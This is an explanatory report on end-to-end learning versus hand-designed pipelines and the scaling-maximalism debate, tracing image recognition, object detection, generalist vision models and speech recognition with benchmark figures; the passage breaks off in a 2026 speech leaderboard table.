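# Will scaled-up end-to-end models keep beating hand-designed pipelines in perception and generation?

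## What separates an end-to-end model from a pipeline, and what does scaling maximalism claim?

Programs that recognise speech, label images, translate text or generate pictures follow one of two broad designs. A pipeline is a chain of separately designed stages, each of which passes a fixed kind of output to the next. An end-to-end model is a neural network whose parts all learn together by reducing a single error measured on the final output. Since about 2010, end-to-end models have replaced most pipelines for these tasks. They have also grown enormously in parameters (the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training), training data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model). Scaling maximalism is the view that more compute, data and parameters will bring the remaining advances without fundamentally new ideas.

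End-to-end training is a way of building a system, while scaling maximalism is a forecast about what happens as systems grow. People often confuse them, but a person can favour one and doubt the other.

### One task, two designs

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) lists four main components of the classical recogniser, which turns recorded speech into written words: feature extraction, acoustic modelling, language modelling and search. Feature extraction cuts the sound into short frames and measures the energy of each frame in each band of frequencies. It is an example of a front end, the fixed processing that turns a raw signal into the trained model's input. The acoustic model scores how well each frame fits each phone, a unit of speech sound. A pronunciation dictionary links phones to words; its entry for "knife" has three sounds, roughly n, ay and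 f. The language model scores how probable a string of words is, and the search finds the string with the best combined score.

In this conventional design, according to *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017), engineers train the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately, and people curate the dictionary by hand. A further step converts between how people say things and how they write them.

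An end-to-end recogniser puts one network in place of nearly all this. The network receives the frames and produces letters or fragments of words, with no dictionary in between, so it has to pick up the silent k of "knife" from examples. One obstacle is that a transcript gives the letters without showing which frame goes with which letter. An early solution, connectionist temporal classification, adds a blank symbol to the alphabet. For every frame the network gives a probability to each letter and to the blank. Many frame-by-frame sequences then spell the same word: over ten frames, the sequence s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank becomes "see" once one merges the repeats and deletes the blanks. The probability of a transcript is the sum over all the sequences that reduce to it:

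P(transcript | sound) = Σ over valid sequences of Π over frames of P(symbol at that frame | sound)

Training raises this sum for the correct transcript. Nobody has to decide which of the sequences was the right one.

"End-to-end" is a matter of degree. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list eight meanings of the phrase in speech recognition, including a single joint model, a single decision based on all the evidence, training on one final measure of error, and using no outside aids such as dictionaries. Many working systems meet only some of these conditions, for instance because they add a language model trained separately on text. People also choose where the model starts, since the usual network takes in hand-picked frequency bands.

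### How one error trains every part

Back-propagation makes joint training possible. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart et al., 1986) describes it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to shrink the difference between the actual and the desired output.

A toy chain with two stages shows the mechanism. Stage one multiplies its input by a number *a*, and stage two multiplies the result by a number *b*. With an input of 1, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the output is 6. The right answer is 5, so the output is too high by 1. How much is each number to blame? A small rise in *b* lifts the output by twice as much, because stage two is working on a 2. A small rise in *a* lifts the output by three times as much, because stage two triples whatever stage one produces. If the error measure is half the squared difference, its slope is therefore 2 with respect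 to *b* and 3 with respect to *a*. Training moves each number a small step against its slope:

new value = old value − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.01, *b* becomes 2.98, *a* becomes 1.97, and the output drops to about 5.87. Repeating the step brings the output closer to 5. The correction reached stage one through stage two, so nobody had to specify what stage one should produce. The same calculation works for billions of parameters in hundreds of layers.

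End-to-end training works only if the model is differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its parameters (its internal numbers). *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) states that in a system of many modules, each module's output must vary smoothly almost everywhere with both its parameters and its inputs. Smoothness in the inputs lets an error pass back through a module to the one before it.

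When a speech recogniser passes its best transcript to a translation program, the transcript blocks the training signal from passing back to the recogniser. A slight change in the recogniser's parameters leaves the transcript the same, until a large enough change replaces one word with another. The slope of the translation error is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined where a word changes, so it can't be used to work out how to adjust the recogniser. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) describes this as a drawback of linking the two programs with transcripts, and describes the alternative of passing on the recogniser's internal numbers, which vary smoothly.

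Bahar, Bieschke and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation*, tried a version of that alternative. They joined a speech recogniser and a translator into one model that keeps both stages, and all the parameters each had already learned, but can be trained as a whole. On four tasks the joined model beat the ordinary two-stage system by up to 1.8 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, and it also beat models that translate directly from speech.

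### What a chain loses

The recogniser followed by a translator is a cascade, a pipeline whose stages are trained models. Its best-known weakness is that an early stage commits to a single output too soon.

Imagine a speaker who mumbles a word that could be "coat" (reading A) or "goat" (reading B). On the sound alone, stage one rates A at 0.55 and B at 0.45. It passes on only A. The sentence then continues with something about eating the hedge. Say that such a continuation has a probability of 0.1 if the word was "coat", coats being what they are, and 0.6 if it was "goat". A system that holds on to both readings multiplies the two kinds of evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1:

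| Reading | Rating from the sound | Probability of the later words | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "coat" | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.17 |
| B, "goat" | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.270 | 0.83 |

The joint system chooses "goat", which has a probability of about 0.83. The chain translates "coat" and is wrong about five times in six in cases like this one. Its second stage may model what goats eat very well, but it can't use that information here because the first stage didn't pass it the word "goat".

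The culprit here is the early commitment, and a chain does not have to commit early. If stage one hands over both readings with their ratings, stage two can do the same multiplication. In the notation of Sperber and Paulik, the ideal cascade picks the translation T that maximises

Σ over transcripts S of P(T | S) × P(S | sound)

and the simple cascade replaces the whole sum with its single likeliest transcript. Summing over every possible transcript is too expensive, so researchers have long passed on a list of the best few, or a lattice, a compact graph of alternative word strings. The idea is still alive: Min, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, argue that cascades keep a place in speech translation if the translator receives several candidates along with learned features of the sound. The classical speech recogniser never had the problem in its crude form either.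 As Prabhavalkar and colleagues point out, it too combines its acoustic and language scores before reaching a final decision. The coat-and-goat case describes a simple speech-translation cascade much better than it describes the old recognisers.

A longer list of candidate transcripts cannot recover information that no transcript contains. Sperber and Paulik give the example "this is my niece, Lucy". Depending on the speaker's intonation, Lucy is either the niece or the person being introduced to her, and Japanese needs quite different sentences for the two meanings. None of the candidate transcripts distinguishes them. The pipeline loses the intonation because it passes only written words to the next stage, and the only remedy is to pass on something other than words.

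### What a chain is good for

The fixed hand-over between stages loses information, but it also lets engineers inspect what passes between them. In a speech translation cascade, they can read the transcript to see which half made a mistake. If a classical recogniser gets a new street name wrong, they can add the name to its dictionary. A hospital can keep the acoustic model and swap in a language model trained on medical text. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list this easy exchange of language models among the strengths of the classical design. They count the loss of modularity as a disadvantage of end-to-end models, because modularity makes models easier to explain and reuse. They also report that the best end-to-end recognisers usually need orders of magnitude more passes over their training data than classical ones.

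A pipeline's larger advantage is that it can use more data. A separate language model can learn from any text, whereas a purely joint recogniser learns only from recordings with transcripts. The gap is wider in speech translation. Transcribed recordings and translated texts are both plentiful, but Sperber and Paulik found in 2020 that recordings paired directly with translations were so scarce that a pure end-to-end model often could not compete with a cascade. Adding the other two kinds of data to training risked bringing back a cascade's problems, since a model that learns from written translations may become less sensitive to tone of voice. These comparisons depend on the date and the language. A dictionary that helps when there are few recordings can become useless or even harmful when there are many, because it contains errors that the data would have corrected.

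Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, argues that joint training breaks down as systems become more complicated. He stacked copies of a 94-weight network trained to reproduce its input, one of ten symbols, after squeezing it through four units. One copy learned this easily, but each extra copy multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five copies, eight runs out of ten had still failed after a billion gradient computations. When he put four copies on top of a digit recogniser that reached about 99.3% accuracy by itself, the whole system learned nothing. He proposed training modules one at a time, though he did not claim to have a general way of doing it. The experiments show that joint training can fail on small problems, but they are a poor guide to the networks people actually use, which avoid such bottlenecks and include shortcut connections that carry the error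 signal past each layer. Networks far deeper than his now routinely train end to end.

### Features, stages and inductive biases

"Hand-designed" covers three different things, and the old document readers that LeCun and colleagues wanted to improve had all of them.

Features are measurements that a designer chooses to take from the raw signal, such as the energy in a frequency band or the position of an edge. In the traditional recogniser, a fixed feature extractor fed a general-purpose classifier, and most of the design effort went into the extractor. Accuracy depended largely on the designer's skill, and designers had to repeat the work for each new problem.

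A pipeline divides a task into stages, each handled by its own module. A document reader had one module to find the relevant field, another to cut it into characters, a third to recognise each character, and a last one to check the result against a grammar. Engineers usually tuned each module separately and then adjusted the assembled system by hand. Boundaries between stages can create problems that the task itself does not have. To train a recogniser on badly cut characters, for example, someone must decide whether the right half of a sliced-up 4 counts as a 1, even though reading the amount on a cheque does not require an answer.

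An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model's structure that favours some solutions before the model has seen any data. The convolutional network, which LeCun and colleagues used to read cheques, applies the same small pattern detector at every position of an image, so it can recognise a stroke in one corner that it learned in another. They defended this choice by arguing that no learning method can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task.

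End-to-end training can remove most hand-designed features and most boundaries between stages, but every network still has some structure, and therefore some inductive bias. This is the basis for the objection that end-to-end systems still contain a good deal of hand design.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for betting on scale is a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the length of one research project, a researcher's computing budget looks more or less fixed, and adding human knowledge of the domain seems the only way to get a better result. Over a slightly longer period, vastly more computation arrives. He sees the same sequence again and again in the history of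 the field:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researchers.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough comes in the end from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

His cases come from games and perception. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which were statistical and used much more computation. Deep learning later took this trend further. In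 vision, researchers once looked for edges, generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, a hand-designed description of distinctive points in an image. These methods were all replaced by neural networks with little built in beyond convolution and a few invariances.

Sutton gives two practical reasons why built-in knowledge gets in the way. Building it in takes time away from work on methods that use more computation, and it complicates a method until the method can no longer make good use of more computation. His deeper reason is that the world is endlessly complex, so people should build in methods for discovering its structure rather than the structure they have already discovered. He grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to.

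Two of Sutton's cases complicate the link to end-to-end training. The chess program of 1997 won by search, with little learning, so the bitter lesson applies to more than neural networks. The hidden Markov models that won in the 1970s became the core of the speech recogniser that end-to-end networks later replaced, so what was a general method in one generation was part of a hand-designed pipeline in the next. This is consistent with Sutton's account, but it also means that "hand-designed" is a relative term and that today's general method may not be the last. Sutton also generalises from a handful of examples that he chose himself, and he does not count the fields in which built-in knowledge is still ahead.

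### From "the game is over" to scaling maximalism

Sutton wrote about which methods win, but others went further and treated scale as the way to reach general intelligence. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern took GPT-3's success as support for an old and radical idea that intelligence may be no more than simple learning units applied to varied experience at a large enough scale.

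The present name grew out of a dispute two years later. DeepMind had released Gato, a single network that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. A columnist at The Next Web wrote that nothing about it pointed towards artificial general intelligence. On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind, answered on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining problems were to make models bigger, safer, more efficient and faster, with smarter memory, more modalities and innovative data, and that solving them would deliver general intelligence.

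The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied at once in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, calling the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He admitted that the label was not entirely fair, because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. Later in 2022 Marcus wrote that the hypothesis was "now generally called scaling maximalism", and defined it as the idea that general intelligence might arise from larger scale without fundamental new innovation. It is therefore mostly a critic's term. Believers had a friendlier slogan, "scale is all you need", which they had on T-shirts, according to Marcus's commentary in Fortune (2025).

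### Three claims of rising strength

Arguments about scaling often slide between three claims, and evidence for a weak one regularly ends up in the service of a strong one.

1. Scale has won so far: in perception and generation, large models trained end to end have overtaken hand-designed pipelines.
2. Scale will go on winning in perception and generation.
3. Scale alone is enough for general intelligence, in the sense of a system at least as capable, resourceful and wide-ranging as a human mind.

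The historical claim is the easiest to check. It would be weaker if hand-designed pipelines still gave the best results on tasks where data and computation have been plentiful for years, or if the winning models turned out to owe their gains mainly to better designs and only a little to their size. Marcus himself largely accepts this claim. He calls Sutton half right. He thinks Sutton is almost correct about the past, in most domains though not all, but finds Sutton's view of the future dubious.

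Past success alone does not establish the forecast about perception and generation. It would count against the forecast if the error of end-to-end models levelled off, as they grew, above that of a rival with designed stages, or if adding a designed stage helped the largest models as much as it helps small ones. If usable data or affordable computation ran out, scaling would stop and the forecast would lapse without being refuted, because nobody would learn what the next hundredfold increase would have done.

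The claim about general intelligence is hard to test because its terms are vague. Taken literally, "scale alone" is already false, since the landmark models also involved changes in architecture or data preparation. But the claim can also be read loosely enough to include almost any invention; de Freitas's own list includes "smarter memory". A fair test requires both sides to say in advance which ideas would count as fundamentally new. The evidence against the claim would then be an important ability that doesn't improve through large increases in model size and data, but does improve once researchers add one of the listed ideas.

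Many people accept the first two claims and reject the third. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes people who hold this position and are investing in other approaches, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, or combinations of neural networks with explicit symbols. They could be right without any consequence for speech recognition, because a network might transcribe and translate better than every existing pipeline and still be unable to reason through an unfamiliar problem.

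## How did learned models replace hand-designed image recognition?

Image recognition is the best-documented case for the claim that scale has won so far, because for eight years rival groups trained programs on the same photographs and evaluated them on the same test. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images labelled by crowd workers. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a yearly competition began in 2010 with about 1.2 million of these images, sorted into 1,000 categories. Each image had only one label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so programs were allowed five guesses. The usual measure, top-5 error, is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

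### Recognition before 2012

A typical early entry had three stages. The first turned small patches of the image into descriptors. SIFT, the most popular descriptor, divides a patch into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. HOG does much the same on a dense grid across a whole window. Both rely on the human knowledge that a change of lighting alters raw pixel values but preserves edges.

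One image yields thousands of descriptors, but a classifier needs a single list of numbers of fixed length, so the second stage pooled them. In the simplest version, engineers clustered descriptors from many images into, say, 1,000 typical "visual words" and counted how often each appeared in a new image. Fisher vectors, a richer encoding, also recorded how the descriptors deviated from the typical ones. The third stage, usually a support vector machine, scored each category with a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

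Only this last stage learned from the labels. If the system mistook a leopard for a jaguar, training could change the classifier's weights but not the grid or the eight directions. People improved those by hand, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that designing new feature functions and writing them up was "a prominent genre of paper". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the competition, reports that such systems won with error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

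### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Trained only on the competition's images, it had an error rate of 16.4%, which was 9.8 points lower than the runner-up's. The runner-up, a Fisher-vector system from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, and the next two teams had 27.0% and 27.1%. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% is for a version of AlexNet trained with extra images.

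AlexNet learned everything between the red, green and blue values of the pixels and the final category scores. People still chose the convolutional structure, the number and size of the layers, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls AlexNet largely an evolutionary improvement over LeNet, the 1990s network family behind LeCun's cheque reader. The big differences were size, data and fast graphics processors. This is close to what Sutton's essay would predict. AlexNet's rivals had the same data but used less computation, and there was no obvious way for their methods to produce better descriptors by using more.

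By 2013 the vast majority of entries were deep convolutional networks. The winning errors kept falling:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, several averaged networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

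A trained person gets about 5% of images wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. The competition's training set stayed about the same size after 2012, so more labelled data cannot explain the sevenfold drop in error that followed. Networks became deeper, and researchers found new ways to connect their layers so that the deeper ones could be trained.

### Object detection loses its stages one by one

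Hand-designed stages lasted longer in detection, which requires drawing a box around every object as well as naming it, than in classification. The winning detector of 2013 still used hand-designed colour descriptors, with a convolutional network only rescoring its results.

That system first used a procedure called selective search to merge neighbouring areas of similar colour and texture into a couple of thousand region proposals, and later stages processed only those. R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues published in 2014, kept the proposals but replaced the old descriptors with a convolutional network run on each region, and it still needed separately trained classifiers. Fast R-CNN (2015) processed the whole image once and trained classification and box adjustment together. Faster R-CNN followed within months and replaced selective search with a small network that shared most of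 its layers with the classifier.

The new proposal network relied on anchor boxes, which were nine templates that engineers placed at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. The network learned to shift and stretch them, but templates that suit cars and pedestrians fit a flagpole badly. Around 2019, anchor-free detectors such as FCOS eliminated the templates by predicting the distances from a point in the image to the four sides of the object's bounding box.

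Duplicate removal remained a hand-designed step. Detectors tend to output several boxes for one object, so a fixed rule keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the boxes that are left. Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area. If two people stand close together, their boxes might each be 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, with one shifted 25 pixels to the right. The shared area is 75 × 200 = 15,000 and the combined area is 125 × 200 = 25,000, so the overlap is 0.6. With the common threshold of 0.5, the rule deletes one person's correct box. A threshold above 0.6 would keep both boxes but let through more duplicates elsewhere.

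DETR, from Nicolas Carion and colleagues at Facebook in 2020, moved this problem into training. It produces a fixed set of 100 predictions, using a transformer, a network in which every element can draw on information from every other. Training then pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing σ with the lowest total cost:

σ* = argmin over σ of Σᵢ cost(object i, prediction σ(i))

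The training loss penalizes wrong labels and badly placed boxes. Any prediction not matched to an object must be labeled "no object", so a second box on the same dog increases the loss. The network therefore learns not to produce duplicates, and no later step is needed to remove them. The early DETR trained slowly and did poorly on small objects. Later versions fixed this partly through new design choices, such as refining each box from layer to layer.

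DETR's successors lead the standard detection test today, but one of the strongest, DETA, brought back duplicate removal.

Meta's SAM 3 is another descendant. Given a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", it outlines every matching object in an image or video. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) report that it scored 54.1 on their own benchmark, against 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people. The score multiplies the accuracy of the outlines by a measure of how reliably the system recognises whether the object is present.

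The systems in this comparison were trained on different data. Meta's team used human and AI annotators to produce 4 million distinct phrases and 52 million outlines. In shorter test runs, SAM 3 scored 23.7 when trained on existing public datasets alone and 47.4 when the new data was added. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from the data.

People also chose how to divide up SAM 3's task. One component predicts whether the object is present, so the rest of the model only has to locate it, and this separation added 1.5 points. The team separated detection from tracking because a detector should treat all buses alike, while a tracker has to distinguish between them. They also trained the system in four stages. So although SAM 3 learned nearly all it does from data, it is not strictly end-to-end.

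### The Vision Transformer crossover

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested an alternative to convolution, the main inductive bias in AlexNet and its successors. They cut each image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and fed these to a transformer as a sequence of tokens, the units a transformer processes. A 224 × 224 pixel image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A convolutional network is built to use the same pattern detectors at every position and to treat nearby pixels as related. Their model, the Vision Transformer, has to learn most of this from examples, including which squares are neighbours.

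The team pre-trained transformers and convolutional networks on datasets of three sizes and compared them on the same recognition tasks. With the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet competition, the transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks, and its larger version did worse than its smaller one. With 14 million images, the transformer and the convolutional networks performed roughly equally. With about 300 million images from JFT, a private Google collection, the transformer performed better.

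A good built-in assumption reduces the number of examples a network needs, because the network doesn't have to learn that assumption from data. But the assumption is only roughly true. For instance, sky is usually at the top of a photograph, and two distant parts of a picture may belong to one object. With enough examples, a network without the assumption can learn both the rule and its exceptions.

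The crossover shows that the ranking of two designs can reverse with scale, so a designed system's lead on a million images does not show that it would stay ahead on 300 million. This is the sequence Sutton described, seen in a single controlled comparison, which his historical examples could not offer. The lesson does not apply far below the crossover, where a hospital with 5,000 scans may remain unless it can start from a model that someone else has trained on far more images.

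The Vision Transformer result concerns only one built-in assumption, convolution, and others may never hurt performance. The amount of training data at which transformers overtake convolutional networks isn't fixed either. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) notes that later researchers matched the original Vision Transformer without the JFT dataset, though with substantial effort. Updated convolutional networks have since matched transformers at equal compute, so the experiment is weaker evidence against convolution than it first seemed.

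### What researchers wrote about

The change also shows in the field's papers. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) used three language models to score the titles and abstracts of 200 papers a year from CVPR, the main computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Each paper was scored from 0 to 10 on five aspects of Sutton's thesis. Scores for learning over engineering and for scalability with computation rose over the period, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, did not rise.

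The ratings measure what researchers wrote about, not what worked, and an abstract may emphasize learning even when the paper depends on careful design. No human experts checked the ratings, although the three models agreed fairly well on four of the five aspects. The instructions also listed deep learning as an example of what deserved a high score, so the rise in scores partly reflects the spread of deep learning itself. Papers with higher scores tended to gather more citations, but citations reflect fashion as well as merit, and the overall score never explained more than 17% of the variation in citations within a year.

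### General-purpose models against specialists

Until recently, even a fully learned vision system did only one task. Researchers now hope to use a single large model for many tasks, with little or no adaptation.

DINOv3, also from Meta, has 6.7 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion images without human labels. Siméoni and colleagues froze it and trained only a small DETR-type detector on top. This system scored 66.1 on COCO, the standard detection test, against 66.0 for the best specialised system, which had adjusted its whole network to the task. Its lead was larger, 66.4 to 64.0, on a version of COCO with unusual kinds of images. DINOv3 also tied with the best specialist, at 63.0, on a leading test of dividing scenes into labelled regions. The systems differed in both training data and size. The runner-up in detection has a backbone of 1.9 billion parameters, and another rival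 scored 65.9 with 300 million, less than a twentieth of DINOv3's size. One frozen model that ties with several specialists is useful, but these results are only weak evidence that larger models do better.

Getting there took more than size, too. The team selected its images from a pool of about 17 billion, and in a shorter run the selected set beat raw images from the pool on all five tests. Longer training then caused trouble. Recognition of whole images kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the model became worse at telling which parts of an image belong together, and in the end it fell below its own early level. The remedy was an extra error term:

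L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the current model's description of one image patch, and the matching row of X_G is an early copy's description of the same patch. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches, so the term penalises the model for drifting from the early pattern of similarities but lets the descriptions themselves change. The damage began to reverse within 10,000 steps. Scaling was worth continuing only because people had diagnosed the fault and designed a correction.

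Models built to generate pictures or video are a more radical test because they weren't designed for perception. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a still image and an instruction, such as to make all objects fade until only black outlines remain. Veo 3 found edges, separated objects and solved small mazes without being trained specifically for these tasks. It scored 0.77 on edge detection, against 0.90 for the best specialist model. On separating objects in 50 easy images, it scored 0.74, below the previous version of SAM. Both Veo 3 scores are the best of ten attempts, and picking the best attempt requires already having the correct answer.

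Veo 3 lost to the specialised models even though it surely used far more training data and computation, the amounts of which Google has not disclosed. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to replace most specialised vision models once they are cheap and reliable enough. They base this forecast on the improvement between two versions. Veo 2 solved 14% of the 5 × 5 mazes within ten attempts, and Veo 3, released only months later, solved 78%. But both versions did worse than chance on puzzles with reflected or rotated shapes.

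A little tuning closed much of the gap within a year. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, added a small amount of vision data to the training mix of Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and called the result Vision Banana. It answers every question with a picture. Asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, it paints the skateboard yellow, and a simple program reads off the yellow pixels. For distance it uses a colour scale, on which a point d metres away sits at

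f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

of the way from black to white. One metre falls at 0.17, ten metres at 0.75 and a hundred at 0.99, so nearby objects get most of the range. People designed this code, and nearby distances get the finer steps because a robot cares more about the cup in front of it than about a distant hill.

The generalist Vision Banana put 92.9% of pixels within about 25% of their true distance, averaged over four datasets, against 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. Its depth training data was all computer-generated. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, it beat SAM 3 by 69.9 to 65.2, with neither model trained on that dataset. A specialist trained on Cityscapes scored 84.2. Vision Banana trailed SAM 3 by 47.5 to 54.1 on SAM 3's own benchmark, where SAM 3 had the advantage of training data from the same source. On that benchmark, Vision Banana was one stage of a cascade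 in which a separate language model first judged whether the object was in the picture.

*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested untuned image generators on 500 examples from each of 11 public benchmarks. Except for depth, the figures below measure overlap with the correct outline, so higher is better.

| Task | Best specialist | Best image generator |
|---|---|---|
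| Depth in indoor photographs (error, lower is better) | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Outlining an object from a description | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Outlining an object that takes reasoning to identify | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Outlining objects in paintings | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Outlining objects in manga | 18.0 | 55.9 |

Specialists beat generators on the kind of image they trained on but lose to them on images that look different. But the generator with the 5.6% depth error had seen depth examples in training, and the best of the other generators had an error of 11.2%. The specialist score on reasoning comes from SAM 3 paired with a fairly small language model. With a stronger one, SAM 3 had already reached 77.0 in Carion and colleagues' tests, so the generators' lead on reasoning may reflect the choice of language model. Several generators failed some tasks completely, and even the strongest ran 10 to 1,000 times slower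 than specialists.

The clearest win for a generalist so far came in November 2026, in judging depth from a single photograph. In *Iris-Z*, Cañada and Garabito (2026) trained an open image generator with 32 billion parameters to produce depth maps as well as pictures, without adding any layers made for depth. Its average error was 2.92% on one set of benchmarks, against 3.12% for MoGe-3, the leading specialist. On MoGe-3's own benchmarks, it was 3.56% against 3.70%, excluding two high-resolution datasets because Iris-Z had not trained at such sizes. The larger of its two versions did better than the smaller, even with slightly fewer depth images. Error had earlier fallen by more, from 3.83% to 3.11%, when the team increased the data nineteenfold, but they also switched from adjusting a small add-on to adjusting the whole network, so scale alone cannot explain that improvement.

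This comparison did not match data or compute either. Iris-Z started from a base model already trained on ordinary images, and it takes about 15 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.4 seconds for MoGe-3. It gets its best results by running the network 40 times and combining the outputs. With 10 runs, a slightly earlier version had an error of 3.13%, level with MoGe-3.

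## How did the same change run through speech and text?

Speech recognition, translation and text analysis moved from pipelines to end-to-end models as vision did, but in smaller steps. AlexNet replaced the descriptors, the pooling and the classifier in a single competition entry. In speech and translation, engineers first replaced one stage of the pipeline with a neural network, and the other stages disappeared over the following years. Researchers still disagree about whether a system that translates or answers speech should transcribe it first.

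### Speech recognition

The classical recogniser searched for the word string W that maximises

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The language model supplied P(W), and the acoustic model supplied the other factor. The acoustic model treated each phone in W as a short sequence of hidden states, usually three, for the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state had its own mixture of bell curves, which gave the probability of the measurements in a frame. The search explored possible strings and dropped unpromising ones early.

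Around 2010 several laboratories replaced only the bell curves. A network naturally estimates the reverse quantity, the probability of each state given the frame, so engineers divided by how common the state is:

P(frame | state) ∝ P(state | frame) / P(state)

The dictionary, the language model and the search could then stay as they were. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft trained such a hybrid on 309 hours of telephone calls. It cut the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) from 27.4% to 18.5%. A 2012 overview by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reports that a recogniser using bell curves needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. The early gain therefore came from a better way of learning rather than more data.

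Training data mattered more once the other stages were removed. Deep Speech 2, which Baidu published in 2015, used one recurrent network (a network that processes a sequence step by step) to turn frequency bands into letters, with the blank-symbol method described earlier. It used no phones or pronunciation dictionary, though a separate language model still helped the search. Baidu trained it on 11,940 hours of English and used almost the same design for Mandarin, where a classical system would have needed a new dictionary. On Baidu's ordinary English test, the word error rate fell from 29.2% with 120 hours of training speech to 8.5% with 12,000. The full system beat crowd workers on three of four tests of read speech. On real recordings with background noise, it got 21.8% of words wrong, compared with 11.8% for the workers.

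Two comparisons tested whether end-to-end speech recognisers were better than conventional ones when both had the same training data, and they gave opposite results. Google reported in 2017 that an end-to-end recogniser trained on 12,500 hours of voice searches had an error rate of 5.6%, against 6.7% for its best conventional system. In 2019 a group at RWTH Aachen University trained both kinds on 960 hours of audiobooks, and the conventional system, a hybrid, made 40% fewer errors on the harder half of the test. Its lead grew when the group used only 100 hours. As with the Vision Transformer, the end-to-end design seems to win only above a certain amount of data, and that threshold later moved. In speech, a better design lowered it. Google's Conformer, a 2020 end-to-end model that combines a transformer with convolution, trained on the same 960 hours and had an error rate of 3.9% on the harder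 half of the test, against 5.0% for the Aachen hybrid.

OpenAI's Whisper (2022) instead kept a plain transformer and increased the training data to 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Whisper and an older network trained on the audiobooks alone both got 2.7% of words wrong on the easy audiobook recordings. On a range of other datasets, the older network averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Whisper's varied training data made it robust to accents, microphones and subjects that neither model had been tuned for.

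Adding more training audio eventually helped less, at least in English. OpenAI trained medium-sized versions of Whisper on different shares of the data. Going from about 54,000 hours to all 680,000 lowered the English error rate only from 10.9% to 9.9%. The average error rate across other languages, which had far fewer hours each, fell from 36.4% to 29.2%.

Whisper no longer leads. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, run recognisers on the same eight English test sets and average the errors. These were some of the standings on 27 March 2026:

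| Model | Average word error | Seconds of audio transcribed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | not measured |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52% | 280 |
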